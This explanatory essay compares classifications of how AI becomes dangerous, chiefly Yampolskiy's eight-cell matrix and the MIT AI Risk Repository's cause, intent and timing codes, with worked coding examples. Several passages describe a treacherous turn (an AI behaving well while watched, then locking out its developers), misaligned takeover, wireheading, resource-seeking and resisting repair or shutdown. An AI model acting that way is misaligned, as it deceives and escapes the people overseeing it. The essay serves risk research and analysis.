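# Classifying pathways to dangerous AI by cause, intent and timing

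## The three questions and what a classification matrix is for

A classification of pathways to dangerous AI sorts the ways an AI system could come to do harm. Most classifications use three questions: whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment, the system's release to end users. A classification matrix is a table with one cell for each combination of answers, such as "human, intentional, post-deployment".

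In a made-up case, a customer asks a health insurer's chatbot how much of a common painkiller she can take in a day. It gives a figure twice the safe limit, and she damages her liver. The harm could be attributed to the AI, which produced the figure, but also to the developers, who chose the training text containing the wrong dose, the insurer, which skipped a check that a pharmacist could have done in an afternoon, or the customer, who trusted the answer. Nobody intended the harm in this case, but it would have been intentional if an angry employee had planted false doses in the training text, even though the customer would have read the same answer and suffered the same injury. As for timing, the injury came after release, but the model had picked up the wrong dose months before.

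Even an easy case has more than one defensible set of answers. Anyone who wants to put it in a single cell of the matrix must first choose which event in the causal chain to classify.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, set out the first of the two best-known frameworks in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), a matrix of the ways an AI system can become hazardous. He published it at a conference workshop in 2016. He mainly argued that deliberately malevolent design is the most important problem in AI safety, at a time when most work in the field dealt with poor design. In *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), Slattery, Saeri and colleagues reworked his matrix into the second framework, a Causal Taxonomy that classifies risks by entity (who or what causes the risk), intent and timing. They used it to sort a database of risks they had extracted from other taxonomies. Researchers at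 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) maintain the database with colleagues elsewhere. It held about 770 risks at its release in August 2024 and more than 1,700 by December 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025).

### Combining the answers

Cross-classifying means sorting the same items by two or more questions at once, so that each item falls in one cell of a grid. A librarian who tallies books by language and separately by date can say how many are in Finnish and how many were published before 1900, but she needs the grid to say how many are both.

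The same holds for AI risks. In the April 2025 version of the database, which had 1,612 entries, Slattery and colleagues attributed 39% of the risks they could code to humans and 41% to AI systems, and classified 34% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. The combined table shows a link between intent and who causes the harm that these separate figures can't show. Intentional human acts after deployment make up 18% of the risks and unintentional ones 5%, while the corresponding figures for AI systems are 5% and 15%. If cause, intent and timing were unrelated, intentional human acts after deployment would make up only about 8% of the risks (0.39 × 0.34 × 0.62, the last being the share of risks after deployment), less than half the share the coders found. These are shares of written descriptions, so they reflect what authors have worried about rather than how often anything happens.

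The number of cells in a matrix is the number of possible answers to each question, multiplied together. Yampolskiy's matrix has two stages (before and after deployment) and four causes (on purpose, by mistake, from the environment, and independently, which means from within the system itself), so it has 2 × 4 = 8 cells. The Repository has three questions with three answers each, including an "other" for risks that are ambiguous or unspecified or that fit more than one answer, so it has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 cells.

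Without its "other" categories, the Repository would have eight cells, as Yampolskiy's matrix does, but different ones. Yampolskiy's four causes combine the question of who or what caused the danger with the question of whether it was intended. "On purpose" and "by mistake" describe what people do, and his matrix has no separate place to record whether an AI system's own harmful act was the expected result of a goal it was pursuing. The Repository separates these questions, so it can record that. It is less specific about environmental causes, though. A cosmic ray that flips a bit in a computer's memory belongs under "environment" in Yampolskiy's matrix, but a coder using the Repository's categories would have to put it under "other".

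### The basic terms

Only eight of the 65 documents behind the April 2025 database defined *risk*, and most of those eight meant some combination of how likely a harm is and how severe. Slattery and colleagues follow the Society for Risk Analysis, a professional body, in defining a risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" connected with developing or deploying AI. This definition is broad and doesn't measure likelihood or severity, so the possibility that a chatbot gives a customer a wrong dose counts as one risk whether it happens hourly or once in ten years.

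A *hazard* is a source of danger, and a *harm* is the damage that follows when the danger reaches somebody. One of the eight definitions, from Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), connects the terms in a formula: risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability. In the medical case, the hazard is a model that states wrong doses, and the harm is liver damage. Exposure depends on how many people ask the model about doses, and vulnerability depends on how badly a wrong dose hurts them, which is worse for someone with a weak liver. Because the formula multiplies the three factors, a developer can bring the risk close to zero by blocking all questions about doses, even if the model doesn't become more accurate. Harm need not be bodily. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, a scale for rating real incidents, has 13 types of harm, including property damage, financial loss and harm to human rights.

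A *pathway* is a route by which an AI system becomes dangerous, described by its causes and its stage. "An employee plants false doses in the training text before release" is a pathway, but "bad medical advice" isn't, because it omits how the advice came to be bad. The Repository has a second classification for entries like this, the Domain Taxonomy, which groups hazards and harms into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Bad medical advice from a chatbot would fit the subdomain "false or misleading information".

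*Coding* means assigning a described risk or event to categories by written rules. A coder who reads that language models can inadvertently reveal private details to users might record "AI, unintentional, post-deployment". Coders can also code real events this way. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, lists the Repository's Causal Taxonomy among the classifications on its site.

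In the debate about very capable AI, *misaligned takeover* means that AI systems gain decisive control over humanity in pursuit of goals their makers did not want them to have. For example, training could leave a system with the goal of acquiring computing power for its own sake, when its developers wanted it only as a means to research, and the system could then seize data centres and power supplies until nobody can stop it. A coup that a general carries out with obedient AI soldiers would not be a misaligned takeover, however bad it was, because the AI would be doing what its makers wanted.

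Such a takeover could begin with a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak or watched, then acts against people once it can succeed. Yampolskiy takes the phrase from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and describes a system that passes all the relevant tests for years while it waits. For example, a research assistant might behave perfectly until it controls the servers it runs on, then lock its developers out. The first visible harm may come long after the problem began, which makes the timing question harder than it looks.

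### What people want from a matrix

Many users want to see what is missing. A list of 1,700 risks doesn't show what was left out, but a matrix cell with few risks is easy to spot. In the April 2025 table, seven of the 27 cells each hold less than 2% of the risks, and six of those seven concern the time before deployment. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the same work, suggests that a heavy focus on deployed systems may cause people to overlook threats from development itself. In ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*, co-author Neil Thompson said that if every organisation attends to one type of risk and overlooks others that matter as much, somebody should notice.

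A cell with few entries is weak evidence of neglect, though. There may be few risks of that kind, or they may be mild. The 2026 article acknowledges that the right distribution of attention depends on how frequent and severe the risks are, which it does not try to measure.

Others hope to use the classification to assign responsibility. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address risks from human decisions with training requirements, and risks from AI systems' actions with technical standards. This seems reasonable as a first sorting, but it does not settle who should answer for a harm. The insurer's chatbot cannot pay compensation, so a coder who records "AI" as the cause must still say whether the developer or the insurer should pay. The same article notes that many so-called AI risks call for human action during design, development or governance.

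A matrix can also help in choosing when to intervene. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* describes a companion database of more than 2,200 countermeasures from 47 frameworks, coded by who should carry out each one and at what stage of a system's life. A company worried about a risk that arises after deployment might start with the measures for that stage, but it should also consider earlier ones. In the medical case, the customer came to harm after deployment, but the cheapest remedies, such as checking the training text and testing the model on dosage questions, were available before.

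The last common use is comparing documents. Authors often give different risks the same name. For example, "privacy" can mean that a model leaks personal details from its training data, or that people should be free from government surveillance. Coding risks by cause shows differences that a shared name hides. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023), by Shevlane and colleagues, and a 2024 framework by Marchal and colleagues both cover the whole life of a system, but the coders found only AI-caused, intentional risks in the first and only human-caused, intentional risks in the second. MIT Sloan's *New database details AI risks* describes the benefit for policymakers as a common language for discussing AI risks at a global scale.

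### Tests of a good classification

People who design classifications usually want categories that don't overlap, that together cover everything, and that are few in number. A list with the headings "misuse", "accidents" and "privacy" fails the first two tests. A thief who uses AI to extract patient records belongs under both misuse and privacy, while a factory whose owners deliberately and lawfully replace its workers with AI belongs under none of the headings. The designer can add headings to cover missing cases, but with too many the list becomes hard to remember.

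In the 2024 preprint, Slattery and colleagues judged that AI risk taxonomies in general fall short of these standards, which they took from a 2013 paper on taxonomy design by Nickerson and colleagues. They wrote that the taxonomies lack exclusivity, full coverage or brevity, and that many are static or rest on ad hoc criteria. The 2026 article is milder. It describes taxonomies that "vary considerably", with many giving up exclusivity for coverage, others giving up coverage for brevity, and few including a procedure for revision. Neither version reports how many taxonomies fail, so it is better to treat the judgment as the opinion of people who have read some seventy taxonomies closely than as a measurement.

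Slattery and colleagues found that the average framework touches on 8 of the 24 subdomains in their Domain Taxonomy, and that the broadest touches on 20. This is good evidence that coverage is partial, although they measured it against their own taxonomy and some frameworks were never meant to cover everything.

The same tests apply to the two matrices. The Repository achieves exclusivity by rule: a risk that could arise both before and after deployment goes under "other", so no risk has two codes for timing. "Other" also includes risks that an author left vague, which helps with coverage. But in the April 2025 version it held 20% of the coded risks on entity, 25% on timing and 31% on intent, and a reader learns little from such a mixed category. Yampolskiy's matrix has no "other" category. He concedes that most of the problems he reports could go in several cells, and he placed each where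 he thought it most likely to occur, which makes the result neat but rather dependent on his judgement. His matrix does best on brevity, since eight cells are far easier to remember than 27, and simplicity was among the reasons Slattery and colleagues gave for starting from it.

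## Yampolskiy's eight pathways

In November 2015, Yampolskiy posted online his matrix of how and when an AI becomes hazardous. He borrowed the idea of an AI hazard from Bostrom, who defines it as a threat that comes mainly from a program's sophistication and only secondarily from the machinery it controls. By this definition, a program that talks a guard into unlocking a door is an AI hazard even though it has no physical body, while a warehouse robot that drops a crate because of a loose bolt is an ordinary industrial hazard.

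Of the four causes in the columns, three are external. The fourth is internal, and Yampolskiy reserves it for changes that a system makes to itself. The rows give the stage at which the system acquired its dangerous property. In his table each cell holds only a letter, which he explains in the text with examples such as these:

| When the AI became dangerous | On purpose (external) | By mistake (external) | Environment (external) | Independently (internal) |
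|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | a: sabotage, military systems | c: misaligned goals, design errors | e: a program from an unknown source | g: recursive self-improvement |
| Post-deployment | b: hacking, a flipped sign in the goal | d: undetected faults, harmful resource-seeking | f: a bit flipped by a cosmic ray | h: the treacherous turn |

### The cells one by one

Cell a covers systems that somebody made dangerous on purpose before release. Yampolskiy's main examples are military robot soldiers, drones and cyber weapons. In 2015 a human still approved each decision to kill, but Yampolskiy thought this was a logistical limitation that armies could remove at any time. The cell also includes sabotage, where a programmer, a tester or even a janitor with access to the code alters it, or somebody deliberately trains the system on unsafe data. Criminals could also build an AI to break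 the law for them, and he cites a news story about a bot that bought drugs and a fake passport online.

Someone can also deliberately make a safe system dangerous after its release (b). A user might lie to it or order it to do something illegal. A hacker could do more damage with a smaller change. Suppose an AI looks for cancer treatments by maximising a score equal to minus the number of cancer cases. If the hacker changes the minus to a plus, the system uses the same skill to cause as many cancers as it can. Yampolskiy also includes the activist who frees an unsafe AI from a laboratory that never intended to release it, although this case fits poorly in a row called "post-deployment".

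Yampolskiy thought mistakes in design (c) were probably the most discussed source of danger. They include bugs, badly weighted goals, and goals so far from human values that the system disregards human safety in pursuing them. If the designers also fail to build a system that accepts correction, it may resist their attempts to repair it or shut it down, which makes all the other mistakes worse. One of his examples hardly belongs in this cell, because it describes a disagreement between societies about what counts as dangerous rather than a design mistake. He says that an AI Islamic State built to enforce sharia might work exactly as its makers intended and still seem malevolent in the West, and that a Western AI enforcing liberal democracy might seem just as malevolent to Islamic State.

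The cell for mistakes after deployment (d) contains faults that nobody caught in time. A speech system might transcribe "recognize speech" as "wreck a nice beach", or a machine that reads thoughts might act on a nightmare. More seriously, even an AI that only answers questions could become dangerous if it sought more computing power to help it answer, regardless of the harm. Many of these faults entered the system during design and surfaced later, although Yampolskiy defines the rows by when the system acquired a fault.

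The environmental cells are the most speculative. Before deployment (e), people might obtain a complete AI from a source they don't understand, such as a signal from an extraterrestrial civilisation, a random search through possible programs, or the uploaded mind of an animal. A company that builds its product on a downloaded model of unknown origin faces a similar but more ordinary problem. After deployment (f), a manufacturing defect or a cosmic ray might flip a bit in memory. Yampolskiy imagines a system whose friendliness depends on a single bit, though he admits this event is very unlikely. The example is more useful as an illustration of hardware faults in general, since a neural network's behaviour depends on a great many numbers at once.

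The last column concerns systems that change themselves. In recursive self-improvement (g), a system rewrites itself to become more capable, then uses the added capability to rewrite itself again. Yampolskiy considers this one of the most likely routes to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The system might acquire goals that no developer gave it, and its growing demand for resources might harm life on Earth.

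Once such a system has superhuman ability (h), it could carry out a treacherous turn. It could also recognise its built-in friendliness as an artificial bias and remove it. It might "wirehead", or tamper with its own reward signal instead of doing the work the signal is meant to reward. Yampolskiy adds that several AIs, each safe alone, could be dangerous as a group.

### Where the cells run together

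Yampolskiy's examples of independent misbehaviour after deployment also include IBM's Watson, a question-answering system that reportedly began to swear after learning from a dictionary of slang. But people at IBM chose the dictionary, so someone classifying the case could just as well call it a mistake, or sabotage if an employee had chosen it out of spite. Resource-seeking likewise appears in the paper under both mistakes and self-improvement. Yampolskiy concedes that most problems fit several cells.

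His other two caveats concern the rows. First, dangerous properties can enter at both stages. A developer might train a system on bad data, and a hacker might then exploit the weakness after release. The matrix has no cell for this combination. Second, he finds the line between the stages "very blurry" for self-improving systems, because they keep changing whether or not they have been released. He suggests dividing these cases by whether the AI has passed human ability, and writes the entry for cell h on that basis. The bottom row therefore means "after release" in three columns and "after the system has become superhuman" in the fourth, which makes it unclear where to place a superhuman AI that a laboratory keeps confined.

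### The argument for putting malice first

The matrix does not rank its eight cells, but Yampolskiy considers AI that is malevolent by design the most dangerous type and the hardest to defend against, because someone who builds a dangerous AI on purpose can include every other kind of unsafe component. For example, they can give a single system a harmful goal, no off switch and the ability to modify itself.

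This is nearly right as a claim about the worst case. A malicious designer who can reproduce any fault a careless one might make can build a system at least as bad as the worst that carelessness could produce. One objection is that she can't plant a fault nobody has thought of, and some of the worst design errors may be of that kind. But malicious designers also make mistakes. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) allow for this when they restate the argument in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, writing that purposeful design is "just as likely to include all other types of safety problems". A malevolent system would then have accidental faults as well as planted ones.

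All of this assumes that a malicious designer has as much skill and money as an honest one. A lone criminal probably would not, but some others would. Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, list eleven kinds of people and organisations that might want a malevolent AI, starting with militaries, governments and corporations.

An even stronger argument is that malicious AI is hard to defend against. Most safeguards need the developer's cooperation, since somebody has to run the tests and install the off switch. They are useless against a malicious developer, and Pistono and Yampolskiy expect her to add defences that stop anyone else from repairing the system. A hacked system is a little easier to deal with, because its developer is still on the defenders' side. Yampolskiy thinks little could be done about either case once AI is widespread. He mentions the proposal that an early,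 benevolent superintelligence with control over the world could prevent malevolent ones from appearing, but thinks it very likely to fail.

He also responds to critics of AI safety research who say that the dangers of future AI are side effects of particular designs, which may never materialise. He argues that their objection doesn't apply to an AI whose maker wants it to be dangerous. This is a good reason for the field to exist, but it doesn't show that malice deserves more attention than error.

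### Why error may be the likelier danger

Difficulty of defence and probability are separate matters, and the argument from malicious design bears only on the first. Suppose that the world builds 1,000 very capable systems, that five are malevolent by design, and that each of the five has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose each of the other 995 has only a 1% chance of doing so, through some error. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is instructive:

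- expected catastrophes from malice: 5 × 0.20 = 1
- expected catastrophes from error: 995 × 0.01 ≈ 10

In this example, error causes about ten times as many catastrophes as malice, even though each malevolent system is twenty times as dangerous as a well-meant one. Malice would be the greater danger if about fifty of the systems were malevolent, or if the catastrophes they caused were much worse. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how common malice is, which Yampolskiy does not estimate. He says that the film plot in which a machine becomes self-aware and rebels is probably the least likely path. This is slightly inconsistent with his entry for self-improvement, where he lists becoming self-aware among the dangers of a route he thinks likely.

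The best count in his later papers suggests that error causes more AI failures than malice does. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) reviewed the 92 incidents then in a public database of AI failures and found some malicious intent in eight, or about 9%. In three of the eight, people manipulated systems on social media into showing inappropriate content or producing hate speech. Two others were hacks, including a cryptocurrency theft, and another was a faked recording of a public official. In the remaining two, Williams and Yampolskiy treated the AI itself as malicious. A video-game opponent exploited a bug to overpower its human players, and rival bots fought over edits to Wikipedia. It isn't obvious that anybody meant harm in those two cases, and without them the share falls below 7%.

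The count gives a bug in a game the same weight as a theft, and it covers only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. It also predates the mass use of chatbots, which gave far more people the means to misuse AI. Above all, no system in the database could have caused the kind of catastrophe that Yampolskiy has in mind. Williams and Yampolskiy themselves say only that, if the examples are representative, most AI incidents are accidents. The earlier timeline of failures by Yampolskiy and Spellchecker can't show whether most incidents are accidents, because they left out hacking and other intentional causes.

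Error is also likely to be common because every developer can make mistakes, including the great majority who wish nobody harm. Even in a paper about malice, Pistono and Yampolskiy begin their account of what is likely to produce a malevolent AI with designers who are merely ill-informed. These designers release a system to the internet without testing it, give it unlimited personal data, set it goals whose side effects they haven't checked, or put it in charge of critical infrastructure.

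How likely malice seems as a cause of dangerous AI also depends on what counts as malevolent. If every autonomous weapon counts, dangerous AI made on purpose is already common and funded by governments, but it may be very rare if the term covers only systems meant to harm humanity at large. In the workshop version of his paper, Yampolskiy calls distinguishing a malevolent AI from "an incrementally more effective military weapon system" an important research problem. He doesn't solve it, though his proposal to make creating malevolent AI a crime could hardly work without a solution.

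The difficulty of defending against malicious designers doesn't mean that people should work on it first. If little can be done about them, an extra year of research on design errors may prevent more harm. The best reply on Yampolskiy's side is that the two kinds of work overlap. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker say that a safety mechanism isn't functional if it can't withstand malevolent people, and one that can should also stop many accidents. But the overlap is only partial, because a company can guard its model perfectly against thieves and still have given it the wrong goal. On the whole, the argument makes malice the natural worst case to design against, but it doesn't show that malice is the most likely cause of harm, and present evidence points more to error.

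### What the neighbouring work added

Four months before Yampolskiy's matrix appeared, Turchin (2015) posted *A map AGI failures modes and levels* on the forum LessWrong. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.) The map sorts AI failures by how far the AI has developed: before self-improvement begins, during the "takeoff" in which it improves rapidly and escapes confinement, and after it has taken over the world. Yampolskiy cites the map several times and thanks Turchin for comments on a draft. The suggestion to divide self-improving systems by ability rather than release brings the last column of Yampolskiy's matrix close to Turchin's scheme.

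Turchin uses the map to ask whether an AI will acquire bad goals before or after it begins to improve itself, a question the matrix leaves out. If the bad goals come first, people have a short period when the AI can't yet hide them well, an idea he credits to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. But he notes that many goals are harmless on a small scale. A thousand paperclips are useful and a trillion are useless, but an AI that set out to make 10³⁰ of them would threaten human existence. Inspectors who looked at such an AI early would see a machine that makes paperclips and might find nothing wrong.

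He also included a failure with no obvious place in the matrix, in which an advanced AI simply stops, perhaps because it has completed its goals or concluded that they are arbitrary. A reader of the post pointed out that this could be disastrous if people had come to depend on the AI.

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, later turned the map into a grid with eight levels of AI and ten columns for who or what is responsible. They describe Yampolskiy's matrix as similar but "with lower resolution". One of the extra columns covers people who knowingly accept a small chance of disaster for profit, such as the owners of a large AI company who put earnings before safety. These owners don't fit well in Yampolskiy's matrix, because they neither want the disaster nor cause it by mistake. Another column covers arms races,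 in which each party acts sensibly but the joint result is bad. The drawback is that many of the grid's 80 positions are empty. Turchin and Denkenberger also leave the relative probability of the risks to future work, so the finer grid doesn't show whether malice or error is the greater danger.

Pistono and Yampolskiy developed the "on purpose" column by considering who might want a malevolent AI and what conditions would help them. They single out two conditions: the absence of an expert board that oversees research, and secrecy, including closed source code. They see both benefits and risks in open code, which lets more people find and fix faults but also lets people without much skill convert a safe system into a harmful one. Their list of who might want a malevolent AI is broader than its title suggests, since it includes people who deny that AI is risky and therefore ignore caution.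 The matrix would put these people under "by mistake" because they are careless.

The 2016 timeline was an attempt to predict future AI failures from past ones. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker listed cases from 1959, when a program called the General Problem Solver failed to solve real-world problems, to 2016, when a chatbot on Twitter became abusive. They saw an exponential trend, but they chose the cases by hand and counted only the first of each kind, and growth in the number of AI products and reporters could produce a similar curve. They drew a rule from the list: "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." They used it to predict, for example, that AI doctors would misdiagnose some patients in ways human doctors would not. The rule is a useful prompt for anyone planning tests, but it is a weak forecast because it gives no date or frequency and so could hardly turn out false.

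Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, revised the matrix most directly. They replaced its two stages with six, from concept to decommissioning, and added codes for a failure's consequences and how preventable it was. They also split both kinds of human cause. A mistake is "accidental" if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it and "negligent" if somebody could have. A deliberate act is "malicious" if the person meant harm and "intentional" otherwise.

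A failure can have several codes at once, which deals with two of the caveats from 2015. For the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients overdoses, Scott and Yampolskiy recorded negligence in design, development and operation. They coded the 2010 stock-market "flash crash" as both accidental and malicious, because trading programs responded badly to trades placed with malicious intent. They admit that judgements of agency and preventability are partly subjective. Their agency scale also measures only human intention, so it has no code for the cause of the treacherous turn, which had its own cell in the matrix.

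## Writing the codebook and coding a risk

Yampolskiy classified examples he had chosen, so he could accept that most of them fitted several cells of his matrix. Slattery and colleagues wanted to classify hundreds of risks that other people had described and to divide the work among three coders, so they needed a codebook, a set of written definitions and rules for coders to follow. They wrote it by applying Yampolskiy's matrix to their material and changing the matrix where it failed.

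### Best-fit framework synthesis

Their method, best-fit framework synthesis, comes from health research. Carroll, Booth and Cooper (2011), in *A worked example of "best fit" framework synthesis*, reviewed studies of what people think about taking medicines to prevent disease. They started from a published model of women's attitudes to vitamins and minerals, which was close to their topic but not an exact match. They turned the model into a list of themes and coded the studies' findings under those themes, so they didn't have to invent every theme themselves.

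As Slattery and colleagues applied it, the method has six steps:

1. Search for the existing frameworks in the area.
2. Pick the one that best suits the purpose.
3. Use it to code a sample of the material.
4. Study the items that don't fit, and look for themes among them.
5. Change the categories, the definitions or the whole structure to make room for those themes.
6. Code another sample with the new version, and repeat until it stops changing.

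Dixon-Woods (2011), in *Using framework-based synthesis for conducting reviews of qualitative studies*, thought the method might especially suit urgent policy questions. It is faster than building categories from the raw material, but the initial framework influences what the reviewers notice. A team that starts from Yampolskiy's matrix will ask whether each risk arose before or after deployment, even if the person who described it never considered timing. To limit this effect, Slattery and colleagues tried to code the exact wording of each risk rather than what they supposed its author meant.

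Slattery and colleagues departed from the health researchers' procedure in one respect. In *"Best fit" framework synthesis*, Carroll, Booth and colleagues (2013) build the starting framework independently of the search for studies to code. Slattery and colleagues took theirs from the documents whose risks they then coded, so the coders applied a revised version of Yampolskiy's matrix to risks from Yampolskiy's own paper. This is unlikely to have affected the results much, since his paper was only one of 65 by April 2025.

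They give four reasons for starting from Yampolskiy's matrix: other authors had cited it often, it was simple, it was comprehensive, and it defined its categories well enough to use. It had 116 citations when they chose it, the fifth most in their set, but by March 2025 sixteen other documents in the enlarged set had more. Citations also don't show that a paper is well made. The definitions are a better reason, although Yampolskiy never says what counts as deployment, which is a large gap.

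### The first working version

Yampolskiy's table classifies AIs by how and when they became dangerous. Slattery and colleagues instead classified risks by how an author *presents* them: as coming from the AI system or from outside it, as intentional or not, and as occurring before or after deployment. They give the example of a person who uses a language model to generate fake news for political gain, and place it under pathway b (on purpose, post-deployment). Yampolskiy also put users who give illegal orders in that cell, but the model in the example doesn't change when it receives the order, so it is easier to say when the risk occurs than when the AI became dangerous.

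The team split Yampolskiy's four causes into two variables, *cause* and *intent*. Cause could be internal (the AI system itself), external (something outside it), both or unclear. Their example of "both" is an AI that somebody programs to seek independence and that then starts to improve itself. Intent could be intentional, unintentional, both, environmental or unclear, and timing could be pre-deployment, post-deployment, both or unclear. That makes 4 × 5 × 4 = 80 combinations, ten times as many as in the original matrix. Yampolskiy's eight pathways occupied eight of them:

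| Pathway | Yampolskiy's cause | Cause | Intent | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | On purpose | External | Intentional | Pre-deployment |
| b | On purpose | External | Intentional | Post-deployment |
| c | By mistake | External | Unintentional | Pre-deployment |
| d | By mistake | External | Unintentional | Post-deployment |
| e | Environment | External | Environmental | Pre-deployment |
| f | Environment | External | Environmental | Post-deployment |
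| g | Independently | Internal | Unintentional | Pre-deployment |
| h | Independently | Internal | Unintentional | Post-deployment |

"Independently" became internal and unintentional. This seems right for an AI that acquires unplanned goals while it improves itself (g), since nobody meant that to happen. It is much odder for the treacherous turn (h), which the AI plans even though its developers don't intend it. The intent question in this version explicitly covered the AI system's intention, and "internal, intentional" was an available combination, yet the team assigned none of the eight pathways to it. Under the definitions they eventually adopted, a coder could record an AI's planned betrayal as intentional, so the treacherous turn has changed category.

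### Three rounds of revision

Three of the authors coded a set of risks with this version and had trouble with the word "cause". Anything that contributes to a risk is in some sense a cause of it, including intentions and the stage of development, which the other two variables were supposed to cover. The coders had mostly been recording who acted, a human or the AI, so they replaced "cause" with "actor".

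They also moved "environmental" from intent to actor. The coders had used it only to record that nobody acted, which doesn't describe intent, and could have coded all of those risks as unintentional. One such risk was that an AI's complexity might cause unexpected bad effects.

Two smaller changes concerned vague descriptions. The coders renamed "unclear" to "ambiguous" because a list with both "unclear" and "unintentional" could lead to errors. They also separated ambiguous risks from risks with a definite source that was neither human nor AI. They were thinking of aliens, which one paper mentioned (perhaps Yampolskiy's, which includes a signal from an extraterrestrial civilisation).

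In the second round, two authors coded more risks and found that two possible answers to each question covered most of the clearly described ones. They kept those two and put everything else under "other". This reduced the codebook to 27 combinations, but it undid part of the first round by giving aliens, cosmic rays and sentences too vague to classify the same code again. Dropping "both" also meant that a danger described as arising in training and again in use got the same timing code as one described with no mention of timing.

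Four experts and potential users reviewed the result in the third round. One objected that "actor" confused AI agents with AI tools, since people use guns to kill but nobody calls a gun an actor. The team changed the word to "entity", which is more neutral. The definition still refers to a decision or action by an AI system, though, so coders must judge whether something that works like a tool has acted.

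Two coders had also noticed that the definitions of intent were not detailed enough. An intentional risk had been defined as one that occurs "due to intentional action", which is circular. The team changed the definitions so that a risk is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it is an unexpected one. Another suggestion was to record how severe and how probable each risk is, because policymakers care about both. The team agreed that this would be useful but left it for later.

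### The final definitions

The table gives the definitions in the April 2025 preprint, slightly shortened, with examples that Slattery and colleagues use to explain them.

| Question | Code | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | A human decision or action causes the risk | Choosing poor training data |
| | AI | A decision or action by an AI system causes the risk | Generating harmful content |
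| | Other | Something else causes the risk, or the cause is ambiguous | Threats from the complex software used to build a model |
| Intent | Intentional | The risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal | An AI that somebody programs to deceive |
| | Unintentional | The risk is an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal | Biases that develop because of incomplete data |
| | Other | The author doesn't clearly specify the intent | Privacy problems with external tools |
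| Timing | Pre-deployment | The risk occurs before the AI's deployment | Weaknesses due to coding errors |
| | Post-deployment | The risk occurs after the AI's training and deployment | Misuse for harmful purposes |
| | Other | The author doesn't clearly specify the time | Doubtful resilience against attacks |

The entity code refers to the *main* cause as the author presents it, so a passing mention of a second contributor needn't change it. Yampolskiy had left a gap around deployment, so the team took it to mean that end users, not only developers, are using the product.

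In the 2026 article, Slattery and colleagues changed the definitions of "other" for timing and entity. The timing definition now includes risks that span both phases, which coders were already labelling "other". The intent definition still doesn't include risks that could be either intentional or unintentional, although coders label those "other" too. For entity, "other" now means that a risk arises from interaction between humans and AI, or that its cause is ambiguous or unspecified. This fits a case in which a driver stops watching the road because the car usually drives well by itself. But the new wording omits the old phrase "some other reason", which would have covered a cosmic ray. A cosmic ray no longer clearly fits, because it involves no interaction between humans and AI and isn't ambiguous.

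The Repository's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, still had the older definitions in June 2026, under which a cosmic ray has an obvious code. Anyone who codes new risks should therefore say which wording they used. The new wording probably made little difference to the risks already in the database. The article doesn't describe any recoding, and the share of risks coded "other" for entity rose only from 20% to 21%.

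### The coding rules

A coder first decides whether an entry describes a risk. Of the 1,612 entries in the April 2025 database, Slattery and colleagues discarded 87 because they didn't fit the definition of a risk. One example in the 2026 article reads only "governance - regulation" and doesn't explain how regulation would be a risk. They left another 135 uncoded for lack of information, which reduced the total to 1,390.

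Three rules apply to the remaining entries:

- Code the risk as its author presents it, without guessing at what the author meant.
- Choose exactly one answer to each question.
- Where more than one answer applies, choose "other".

The rule about the author's presentation comes from grounded theory, a tradition in social research that builds its categories from what people say. It keeps the coders' opinions about AI out of the database and gives them something definite to check when they disagree. The drawback is that a risk's code can depend on the grammar of the sentence describing it. Slattery and colleagues concede that some authors probably held developers responsible for biased systems but wrote phrases like "the model generates…", which led the coders to record AI as the cause.

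The published rules also don't distinguish entries that coders should leave out from entries they should code as "other". Nearly a hundred risks, about 7% of those coded, have "other" for all three questions. It is hard to see how these differ from the 135 that were left out because they lacked enough information to code. Coders might have excluded both groups or included both, depending on how strict they were.

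### Four risks coded

The four descriptions below come from the preprint, but none has a complete set of final codes there. An asterisk marks a code that follows from the rules but that Slattery and colleagues did not assign.

| Description | Entity | Intent | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person uses a language model to make fake news for political gain | Human* | Intentional | Post-deployment |
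| Coding errors leave vulnerabilities in a model | Human* | Unintentional* | Pre-deployment |
| "AI trained with incomplete data may accidentally be biased against some groups" | AI* | Unintentional | Pre-deployment* |
| Generative models need large amounts of electricity, cooling water and rare metals | Other* | Other* | Other |

The fake news is easy to code. A person acts for political gain and expects the false stories that result. The model must already be available to users, or the person couldn't use it this way.

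Programming errors are nearly as easy to classify. People make them, or did when the codebook was new and AI systems didn't yet write much of the code, and nobody expects a particular error when writing a program. Slattery and colleagues use this example to illustrate "pre-deployment", even though an attacker might not exploit the weakness until years after release. The timing code here refers to when the flaw arises, not when it harms someone.

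The biased system is harder to code, even though this kind of risk is among the most common in the database. The word "accidentally" makes the intent "unintentional". Under the rule about presentation, the entity is probably "AI", because the sentence is about an AI that may be biased and mentions no people. But somebody chose the incomplete data, and the codebook gives "choosing poor training data" as an example of a human cause. If the sentence had read "developers who choose incomplete data may build a biased system", the code would be "human" for the same chain of events. For timing, the example of the coding errors suggests "pre-deployment", since the bias enters during training. Yet the team coded 61% of unfair discrimination risks as post-deployment and only 18% as pre-deployment, perhaps because the descriptions of those risks were about the unfair decisions and not the training.

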